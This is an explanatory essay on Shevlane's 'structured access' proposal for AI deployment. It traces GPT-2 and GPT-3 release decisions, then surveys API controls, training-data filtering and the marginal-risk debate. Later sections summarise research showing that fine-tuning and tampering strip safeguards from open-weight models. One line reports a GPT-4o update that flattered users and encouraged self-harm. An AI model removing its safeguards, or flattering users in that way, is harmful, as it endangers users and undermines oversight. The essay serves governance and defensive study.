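# Toby Shevlane's "Structured Access": Lending an AI Model's Capabilities Without Releasing the Model

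## Where the paper came from

In "Structured Access: An Emerging Paradigm for Safe AI Deployment", Shevlane (2022) argues that developers of risky AI models should let people use them through a controlled interface instead of publishing them for anyone to download. Outsiders could then use and study a model, and the developer could still intervene if they used it to cause harm.

Toby Shevlane was a doctoral student in law at Oxford when the paper came out in January 2022. AI researchers generally put the models they built online. His proposal went against that custom and grew out of two occasions when OpenAI tried something else.

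A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the network makes predictions from a large amount of data (a language model predicts the next word of a text), and a computer adjusts the weights to improve those predictions. Training can cost millions of dollars, but the result is a file, and anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or training it further on new data.

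Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Shevlane's paper calls this "open source", a term borrowed from software. A developer who wants to keep the weights private can instead offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and get the outputs back. APIs are much older than language models. Uber, for example, can use one to build Google Maps navigation into its app without seeing Google's algorithms.

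### Why researchers gave their models away

In his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which covers the same events, Shevlane traces the custom of open release to the way AI researchers earn credit. Their careers depend on publishing short papers, typically about eight pages, at a handful of large conferences. A paper reports an experiment, and the code behind it is something like a biologist's lab notebook. Reviewers look kindly on authors who link to their code. When rerunning the code would take weeks and thousands of dollars, colleagues expect the authors to upload the trained weights too, so that others can check that the model performs as described.

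Researchers therefore released many of the world's most advanced models as by-products of the scientific process, with what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity". The field treated the models as findings, although they were also working tools that anyone could use, and authors did not have to consider what strangers might do with them. Shevlane says the custom also lasted because it let researchers avoid moral questions. A researcher who sells a model to particular companies or governments soon faces such questions, while one who uploads it for everybody can remain ignorant of how people use it.

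By 2018 some people in the field wanted to change this. They spoke of "publication norms", meaning standards for when and how AI researchers should publish work that might cause harm. That year a group of mostly Oxford and Cambridge academics and OpenAI staff published a report called *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It raised but did not answer the question of whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, soon wrote into its charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. According to Shevlane, no other prominent lab was making that argument in public.

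Governments had intervened in other sciences with dangerous results. When two research teams worked out in 2011 how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, a federal advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, and the US government backed it. No government did the same in AI, so any publication norm had to come from the researchers themselves. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took up the subject, could not impose one. One interviewee told Shevlane that "Leverage in this space is being attached to a big computer," and a Partnership employee described how little power it had over what researchers chose to do.

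The debate was about which information (papers, code and weights) to release and when. Shevlane argues in the structured access paper that controlling the flow of information has limited effect. The first large experiment with publication norms had already given some reason to think so.

### GPT-2 and the limits of holding back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with a surprisingly coherent story or news article. The full model had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI feared that people would use it to flood the internet with fake text, so it published a version with 117 million weights and withheld three larger ones. In May it named this approach "staged release", meaning that it would release larger versions over time while watching how people used the smaller ones.

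A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described how OpenAI made the decision. Staff had been playing with the model during 2018, and some urged the company not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Cameron remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport that winter and being startled by how good the model had become. The motive was partly fear of this model, but Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing", meant to get the field used to caution before it built models that would need it. There was also some rivalry, because OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did. In January, Google researchers had listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system.

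Staged release works only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. The methods behind GPT-2 were mostly public already, and the computing for one training run cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, so many groups could try to build an equivalent.

The first serious challenge came in late May from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Their model, Grover, specialised in fake news articles. The team published its training code and smaller models, and gave the largest one to researchers who asked by email, after a web search on the person's name. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 and a plan to publish it. It had taken about 200 hours of work and roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google had supplied for free. OpenAI's policy chief talked to Leahy about Russian disinformation and did not quite succeed. What changed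 Leahy's mind was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with superintelligent AI, who conceded that GPT-2 itself would do little harm and argued that the norm of caution was the thing worth protecting. (Leahy's copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

Two graduate students at Brown University had no such conversation, and in August they put a full-sized copy online under the title "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". They had used $500,000 worth of free Google computing, most of which they said was wasted, and one of them thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to provide the computing, since it wanted researchers to build large models on its own chips rather than Nvidia's. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that users could steer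 more easily. It asked them to avoid harmful uses, though its own researchers wrote that the request had no legal force. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Shevlane nevertheless counts staged release as a partial success, which seems fair. A malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download something comparable to the full model. Several companies also followed OpenAI's schedule. The Israeli company AI21 did so even though it said it thought the fake-news risk was overblown. Nvidia withheld the weights of an even larger model, which Cameron says it did to avoid bad press. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. At the end of the year, OpenAI found that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. GPT-2 is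 therefore weak evidence about the value of delay, though it is somewhat better evidence about how long a lab can maintain a delay when a student can get free computing power.

Staged release also kept researchers from studying the withheld models, a problem that bears more directly on Shevlane's later proposal. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in *not* releasing such models, because researchers who could not study them would have no defence ready when an adversary built one. But OpenAI did not trust academic labs to keep a copy of the weights secure. As long as researchers needed a copy of a model to study it, OpenAI could not satisfy both concerns.

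### GPT-3 and the internal tool that became a product

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often pick up a task from a description and a few examples typed in by the user, with no further training. It answered trivia questions, corrected grammar and wrote news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones.

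OpenAI never published the model's weights. In June 2020 it began offering outsiders access through an API, which by Cameron's account had started around January as a tool for OpenAI's own staff. The company had noticed with earlier models that the more colleagues tried one out, the more they discovered about it, so some researchers built a proper service. People then saw that it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had become a for-profit company by this time, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Cameron mentioned that OpenAI needed income and wanted to show Microsoft that it could earn some.

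Safety was also a consideration. A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". The API let researchers study a model without OpenAI having to trust them with the weights, and OpenAI could set rules for its use and cut off people who broke them. GPT-3 also took longer to copy than GPT-2, since training it cost an estimated $5 million. As of February 2022, nobody had published an equivalent.

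Shevlane allows that OpenAI's arrangement may have emerged mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus. The inside story comes largely from one employee, Cameron, though his readiness to talk about money makes it more credible as an account of motives. The leading example of structured access was therefore not designed as a safety measure from the start. Structured access can still be used for safety, but a company's commercial reasons for keeping a model to itself can be hard to tell apart from its safety reasons.

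The API also worked against one of OpenAI's precautions. The researchers behind GPT-3 worried that the model would encourage others to race towards more powerful AI, so they delayed their paper by some months and, as Cameron recalled, made it deliberately dull. It appeared in May 2020 without a company blog post. In July, early users of the API began to show off GPT-3 writing working software. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from those weeks and found that mentions of the model rose from almost none to around 900 every three hours. Leahy, who by then was studying such models full time, thought that demonstrating the power of scale might be among the most dangerous things anyone had done. If he is right, keeping the weights private does not help much, because the danger came from people learning that the method worked.

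In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Shevlane noted that developers had not shared many of the most capable models of the past year at all. Outside researchers could not examine those models for dangers, and nobody outside the labs benefited from them. Structured access was meant to avoid the drawbacks of both releasing a model and withholding it.

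### The thesis, the chapter and Shevlane's later work

Shevlane had been working on the question for some years. In a 2020 paper, Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, examined whether publishing AI research reduces misuse or adds to it. Shevlane held research posts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at GovAI while working on the doctorate.

The thesis draws on 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most about an hour long. Shevlane met some interviewees at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to paper authors. The great majority never replied, and those who did were probably more interested in risk than their colleagues. Several interviewees seemed to regard Shevlane almost as a journalist and defended the existing system. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how particular decisions came about, but not of what AI researchers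 in general believed.

The thesis takes its central concept from Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project. A "knowledge-control regime" is an arrangement, formal or not, that settles who has which rights and duties over a piece of knowledge. Patents are one example and military classification is another. Shevlane compares three attempts to build concern about risk into such regimes: the staged release of GPT-2, the GPT-3 API, and the ethical review of papers that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2020. (Reviewers there flagged 13 papers on ethical grounds and the conference rejected four of them, in a year when it accepted nearly 2,000.)

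One finding raises a doubt about the structured access paper's focus on weights. People in all three cases tended to start with what they could practically control and then identify that as the source of the risk. A lab can hold on to weights that cost millions to produce far more easily than it can contain an idea, and Shevlane thinks this is a large part of why the GPT-2 and GPT-3 decisions centred on weights. The paper's focus may still be right, but weights are not necessarily the most dangerous thing a lab produces just because they are the easiest to lock up.

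The thesis is mostly description and explanation, and Shevlane makes recommendations in the paper. The first version of the paper, dated 13 January 2022, called the proposal "structured capability access", which became "structured access" in the second version, dated 11 April. On 25 April, Shevlane joined the AI company DeepMind as a research scientist, and he declares the company's commercial interest in the subject in the thesis. By then, Oxford University Press had begun to publish chapters of Bullock's *The Oxford handbook of AI governance* (2022) online one at a time, ahead of print. Shevlane's paper is chapter 31 of the printed volume, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024), and Purdue University's *AI Governance Virtual Book Launch* (2024) took place in April of that year.

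At Google DeepMind, Shevlane led the 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks", which shifted the focus from how to release a model to what to test it for before release. Shevlane has since left to found Mantic with Ben Day, a machine learning researcher. The London company builds AI that forecasts world events. It made its public debut in August 2025 with $4 million in early funding, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*.

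## Sharing a model and lending its capabilities

Shevlane (2022) defines structured access as building "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The interaction needs what Shevlane calls use controls to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm. It also needs what he calls modification and reproduction controls, to prevent the user from getting around the use controls by modifying or reproducing the system.

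The second half of the definition matters because users could otherwise easily undo the first. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse questions about poisons, then publishes the weights and training code. A user can retrain the model until it answers, or remove the code that penalises unsafe answers and run the training again. The refusals would then restrict only users who chose to keep them. Structured access therefore excludes a carefully built model that anyone can download and alter. It also excludes a model that nobody outside the developer can use.

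The proposal rests on the premise that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and on the right computer it can do tasks such as drafting an essay or sorting social media posts by political leaning. A developer who uploads the file gives away both. But the developer can instead keep the file and let people use the tool remotely, much as a building's owner can issue a keycard that opens only certain rooms and can be cancelled later.

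### Why choosing what to publish is not enough

A developer who wants to prevent only the harmful uses of a technology needs a way to separate them from the beneficial ones. Partial disclosure can do this for factual information. For example, a country can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts about them secret. But a weapon's blueprint or a model's weights are what Shevlane calls "how to" information. The good and bad applications all draw on the same content, so there is no separate harmful part to withhold. Shevlane concludes that there is "no sweet spot" because users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it however they like.

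The paper's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published in 2019 without the final piece of code, which produces the text, because its makers worried about offensive replies. Users could get no replies until they found substitute code online, and then they could get all of them, including the offensive ones. Shevlane allows that people who take this trouble may be more responsible on average, but the filter is very imprecise. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was also imprecise, since the smaller models were worse at writing fake news mainly because they were worse at everything. It also did nothing to stop people from modifying the models. Shevlane therefore classes the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

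I think the "no sweet spot" claim is right about a finished model but too strong as a general rule. A developer can change what a model learns before publishing it, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Where that works, users get a model that is useful for many things but bad at some harmful ones.

Another problem with disclosure is that nobody can reliably take information back. In the thesis, Shevlane considers an apparent counterexample in which Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after realising that it had no right to sell them. Amazon could do that only because its own software ran the devices, and a customer could still have saved the file elsewhere. Recipients also pass information on. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, before it released the weights, and Solaiman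 (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, records that the weights leaked 12 days later. Websites that host models can delete them, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated people can still find copies.

Lending a tool avoids much of this, because the developer can approve one use, refuse another, monitor use and change the rules. The thesis calls the first advantage risk disaggregation. OpenAI had to make each decision about GPT-2 for a whole model, but the GPT-3 API let it decide on each application separately. Its rules for GPT-3 covered medical diagnosis and the classification of people by protected characteristics, neither of which had featured in its discussion of GPT-2. Shevlane sees this as another case of a lab attending to the risks it can control, although GPT-3 was also more capable and OpenAI had had longer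 to think.

The developer still has to recognise a bad use. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate, got a PhD student with access to OpenAI's API to run prompts for a series of self-help blog posts. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped by choice after a couple of weeks. The problem was that readers thought a person had written the posts. OpenAI could not see this from its end, and nothing in the text itself was objectionable.

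The second advantage is iteration, or learning from use and adjusting. It addresses the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, in which people can no longer reverse a technology's spread by the time they understand its effects. Under staged release, OpenAI had to guess how people would misuse a large model by watching a smaller one, and it could not undo any release. With the API it could watch the large model itself. In April 2021 its monitoring detected players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter. One of its policy staff said they were "somewhat surprised" by the case, which is some evidence that a lab cannot write all the rules in advance.

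However, a developer has a commercial reason not to reverse its decision to permit a use, since prohibiting it would hurt customers who have built businesses on it. Shevlane expects that developers and customers will usually agree on some change. A developer can also see through an API which applications exist, but not necessarily how they affect society.

### Two cases from biology

Structured access is older than AI. For example, some laboratories print DNA sequences to order, so customers get the DNA without getting the machine that makes it. The laboratories screen orders for attempts to make a bioweapon. As the machines spread, customers can avoid the laboratories that screen, so some people want manufacturers to build locks into the machines. AI developers face the same problem when a comparable model is available for download.

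AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists the system's predictions for proteins associated with COVID-19 without letting them run the model. It had first shown the results to colleagues at the Francis Crick Institute in London, who encouraged it to release them to scientists generally. Shevlane groups this with cloud services because the model stayed on hardware that the biologists did not possess. The case fits the definition of structured access only loosely, since the biologists did not interact with the system.

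The case also shows that a tool's output is information. DeepMind could not recall its predictions once it had published them, just as it could not have recalled published weights. That hardly matters for predictions about proteins that scientists want to study. But if a model writes working attack code, the developer has to block the code before it reaches the user, because closing the account afterwards does not remove the user's copy.

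### Structured transparency and the gradient of release

Shevlane took part of the idea from structured transparency, which means arranging who can learn what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which shows the police whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. In Shevlane's account, structured transparency governs what people know about an AI system, while structured access also governs what they can do with the system. The two overlap, since a developer has to conceal parts of a model's design to stop people rebuilding it, but could still let researchers run tests that reveal something about how it works.

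Solaiman's gradient, published a year after Shevlane's paper, arranges the ways of releasing an AI system from fully closed to fully open. The last column below applies Shevlane's definition to each option.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example | Structured access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No use of the model | DeepMind's Gopher | No |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over time | GPT-2 | Not if they are unrestricted downloads |
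| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes, if the developer enforces limits |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 | Yes, if the developer enforces limits |
| Downloadable | The model, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B | Only if the copy resists alteration |
| Fully open | The model, data, code and other components | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

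The gradient measures how much a developer makes available, so an API with no rules would be in the same row as GPT-3. It would not meet Shevlane's definition of structured access, which depends on the controls that come with the access. Solaiman still describes API access as favourable for structured access, because researchers can study the model while the developer tracks their activity.

Releasing a model openly does not always let more people use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between what a developer makes available and what people can use. They estimated that running even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, took at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips. Anyone could pay a few dollars to send text to a closed model through an API. That convenience helps people with little technical skill, including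 some with bad intentions, so an API with poor controls can widen access to harmful uses.

### What people learn from using the tool

Lending a tool also gives away some information about how it works. Shevlane concedes in a footnote that an alien who drove one of our cars could learn something about its workings without seeing a blueprint. Someone using a model through a website learns, at a minimum, that its abilities are achievable. Solaiman reports that a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI helped determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. A user can also train a new model on the original model's outputs.

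Connor Leahy worried that the danger of GPT-3 was in showing that the method worked, and several Chinese groups later built similar models. On this view, as the thesis puts it, an API is like the drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Much of the information that leaked came from OpenAI's published papers, so Leahy's worry is partly an argument against publishing papers. Structured access governs only one developer's copy of a model, and it becomes less valuable when others build their own.

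### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made a more general objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024). They argued that people should judge open models by their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add to what closed models, web search and other existing technology already allow. An analyst first identifies a threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst then assesses what risk an open model adds, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the assessment depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

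They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce, and many ran on an ordinary laptop. They also warned against assuming that a closed model is safe, since its safeguards can fail. The same year, the US government's telecommunications agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the capacity to monitor them and act, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

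Shevlane's paper makes no such comparison. It shows that a developer has more control over a model it lends than over one it publishes, but not that this control prevents harm. If an equally capable model is free to download, anyone the API refuses can use that instead.

OpenAI applied the test to itself in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Wallace et al. (2026) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 and perhaps slightly better than the open models in biology. They concluded that the release would do little new harm. They gave the comparison extra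 weight because OpenAI could do little after release. Shevlane makes the same point about irreversibility, but here it informed a decision to publish.

Critics mostly object to the baseline. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls it "a moving target", set by the company without outside oversight. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* points out that if every developer compares its model with the latest one available, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the one before, twenty releases would multiply it by more than two and a half. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this way of judging open-weight models a "slippery slope", and considers the problem worse for them than for closed models, which a company can withdraw.

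Another reply, from GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, is that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless model adds to the damage even if it can do nothing new. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's lives.

These replies convince me that marginal risk should not be the only standard, but the comparison is still useful. We have to compare a model with what people can get today to know whether one lab would prevent harm by withholding it. Judging whether the overall danger has become intolerable requires a fixed baseline. Developers have often confused the two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers' baselines ranged from earlier states of the world to their own previous models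 and their competitors' current ones.

The latest form of the argument appears in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) proposed there that the precautions for an open release should depend on how the model compares with the best closed models. Under their proposal, a model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, and one well below them needs much less. They accept that small increases in risk can compound, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

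They also recommend structured access for models of intermediate risk. Their example is GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and an API, and only later to anyone who wanted the weights. This gives defenders some time and lets the developer discover problems while it can still withhold the weights. The developer loses control once it releases them, so structured access here works as an improved kind of staged release.

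What a leading lab gains by keeping its weights private depends on how far behind open models are. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. That is about as long as OpenAI's caution delayed public access to something like GPT-2. A few months may help a good deal if defenders use them to fix software. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

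### Benefits that the paper does not weigh

Shevlane accepts that open release helps researchers and product developers modify and extend a model, and hopes that better interfaces will recover some of these benefits. He does not consider which benefits an interface cannot recover. Several depend on the user having a copy that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run open models on their own systems during an attack, and that people can use them without a reliable internet connection.

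Kapoor and colleagues mention research that needs a model without safety filters, such as simulations of online behaviour that include toxic remarks. They also argue that easily customised models could reduce the risk that many products fail in the same way because they all depend on one system. However, some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and developers of open models generally do not see the user feedback that helps closed-model companies improve their products.

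There is little disagreement about releasing models without dangerous capabilities. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but its head, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models of this kind "a public good" in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) and says the company has never advocated banning open weights. The difficult cases are models that are both dangerous and very useful. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added risk, or account for what is lost by not releasing it. Shevlane's paper has no method for doing so either.

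## How the controls work and where they fail

Shevlane distinguishes software-level use controls, which are part of the AI system, from procedural ones, which are part of the process for getting access to it. His example is a developer that does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. A software-level control would be to remove medical text from the training data so that the model never learns the subject, but this would also take that knowledge away from nursing students. A procedural control would be to check users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Nursing students could then still use the model's medical knowledge, but the developer would have to find out what people really want it for.

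Both kinds depend on modification and reproduction controls, since someone with the weights could teach the model medicine again. The basic controls are keeping the weights and training code private and protecting the servers from theft. How much more a developer can do depends on whose computer runs the model.

### Locks on a downloaded model

Some AI systems have to run on the user's own hardware, such as those in self-driving cars, which cannot count on a good internet connection. The developer can still restrict such a system to selected customers or require a licence key that expires, but cannot monitor how customers use it.

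Shevlane's paper lists three technical protections for these cases. In "deepobfuscation", the developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and releases only the smaller one. This model conceals the original's structure and is harder to fine-tune. MimosaNet adds weights that don't affect the model's performance unless someone changes them, in which case performance changes drastically. The third protection encrypts the model so that it works well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in secure hardware.

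These methods make a model harder to alter or copy but do little to limit how a legitimate user uses it. Someone with a valid key can use an encrypted model for anything it can do. Shevlane calls local deployment "an uphill struggle" and clearly prefers cloud deployment.

Restricting how people use a model once they have its weights has not become much easier since Shevlane's paper. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* considers two stronger ways to restrict use and expects both to be useful only in niche cases. One ties a model to particular secure hardware, which many developers could not afford. The other is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Current versions can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but GPT-3 had thousands of times as many.

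### Models that never learned the dangerous part

Open-weight models have no such locks, so their developers rely mainly on training them to refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences. For each model, at least one kind of tampering removed the safeguards while leaving the model nearly as capable as before. Developers often report that their defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to *Open Technical Problems*, when other researchers test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps (a step is one round of adjusting the weights).

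Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. The alternative, the software-level control in Shevlane's medical example, is to stop the model from learning the subject at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version dropped all flagged documents, over 8% of the total, while a milder one had a small language model check some of them and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

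O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence so far that a downloadable model can keep a use control. But the tests measured answers to questions about related biology, not the ability to make a weapon. The fine-tuning was a demanding test by the field's standards, but it took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and a determined attacker could use much more computing power.

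The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. They did well on questions about a scientific paper when they could read its abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could also read it without the model. They also suggest that a provider hosting a filtered model could connect it to a library of sensitive material for trusted users only. This would avoid the main drawback of removing medicine from Shevlane's imagined model, because the nursing students could still use the medical material.

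Two studies used medicine as the forbidden subject because small models can learn enough of it for researchers to measure the loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology. An unfiltered model could match its grasp of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, since an unfiltered model then needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the filtered one.

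In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered documents and also interrupted training at regular intervals to push the model away from medical text. For a model with a billion weights, this raised the fine-tuning needed to undo the effect from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, which is still only about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. It is also far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because Glarou and Jaggi counted the effect as undone once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and answering exam questions may take longer to relearn.

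Filtering training data does not always work. *Open Technical Problems* notes that it was ineffective in OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, and that it seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Shevlane's claim that there is "no sweet spot" may well hold for training data about hacking too.

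The Chinese developer Moonshot nevertheless tried to limit hacking ability in a model it was about to publish. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company measured how well the model wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor mainly in the later stages of training, so Moonshot probably made the change there, where changes are easiest to undo. It also offered the model through an API first. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on 23 October that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, so it had twelve days in which it could have decided not to release them.

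### GPT-3's rules

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can restrict how people use it, as OpenAI did with its early rules for GPT-3. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It decided on the rest, including writing social media posts, case by case, depending partly on how sensitive the subject was.

Companies needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3. Staff checked the plan against the rules and sometimes asked for changes, such as requiring users to log in. They could also ask for test accounts and try to misuse the product themselves. OpenAI turned down products that were too open-ended, because an app that gave users everything GPT-3 could do would let them avoid the other rules. By early 2022, OpenAI had dropped its waiting list and let anyone in an approved country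 sign up, so reviewing products mattered more than vetting individuals.

A company could use GPT-3 to restrict a product to one subject. Shevlane's example is a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. Whenever a user asks a question, the app adds it to the end of a fixed text and sends the whole text to GPT-3. The fixed text starts with two mathematical questions and their answers. The third question is who ran for the Democrats in the 1996 US presidential election, and the answer is an apology that the chatbot only deals with mathematics. GPT-3 continues the text by answering the user's question, and if it follows the pattern, it declines questions on other subjects. OpenAI could check automatically that the app kept sending the same fixed text. But the text contains only one example of a refusal, so it makes off-topic answers less likely without ruling them out.

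According to Shevlane's thesis, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021. Checking them all would have taken more than 37,000 people reading full time. OpenAI therefore built classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, including one that looked for political content in case someone used GPT-3 for election propaganda. Cameron, the senior employee who described the GPT-2 decision, wanted software to do 95% of the work.

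Automatic checks make mistakes that a human reader would not. After AI Dungeon's makers added a filter at OpenAI's request, players complained that it blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Some also objected to the loss of privacy.

Whether a use is acceptable can depend on its context, a problem that a better classifier would not solve. One of Shevlane's interviewees said OpenAI might be unable to tell a researcher studying fake news from someone producing it, since both would ask for the same text. Even when OpenAI knew the context, it could struggle to write a rule. Cameron did not mind a user showing GPT-3 to friends or quoting it in a paper, but did not want anyone questioning it about Mohammed in front of a London audience. Cameron said it was very hard to write legal terms that allowed the first two uses and forbade the third.

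### Restricting people and restricting requests in 2026

Anthropic has since used stricter versions of both approaches. In April 2026 it limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice.

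In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. This system distinguishes between individual requests, whereas OpenAI's review of GPT-3 products mostly distinguished between applications. A false alarm also does less harm, because a user with a harmless question can still get an answer from the weaker model. Shevlane's paper had suggested giving different kinds of users different levels of access, and Anthropic's two releases together come close to that.

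*Open Technical Problems* acknowledges that people can get around the safeguards on hosted models too, but with a hosted model the provider can respond. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version.

### How long it takes others to catch up

In his thesis, Shevlane argues that the cost of training delays others in building equally good models, and he calls this barrier a "compute moat". GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, which took about 2.5 × 10²¹. GPT-2 generally fitted on one graphics chip, while GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which required skilled engineers as well as money.

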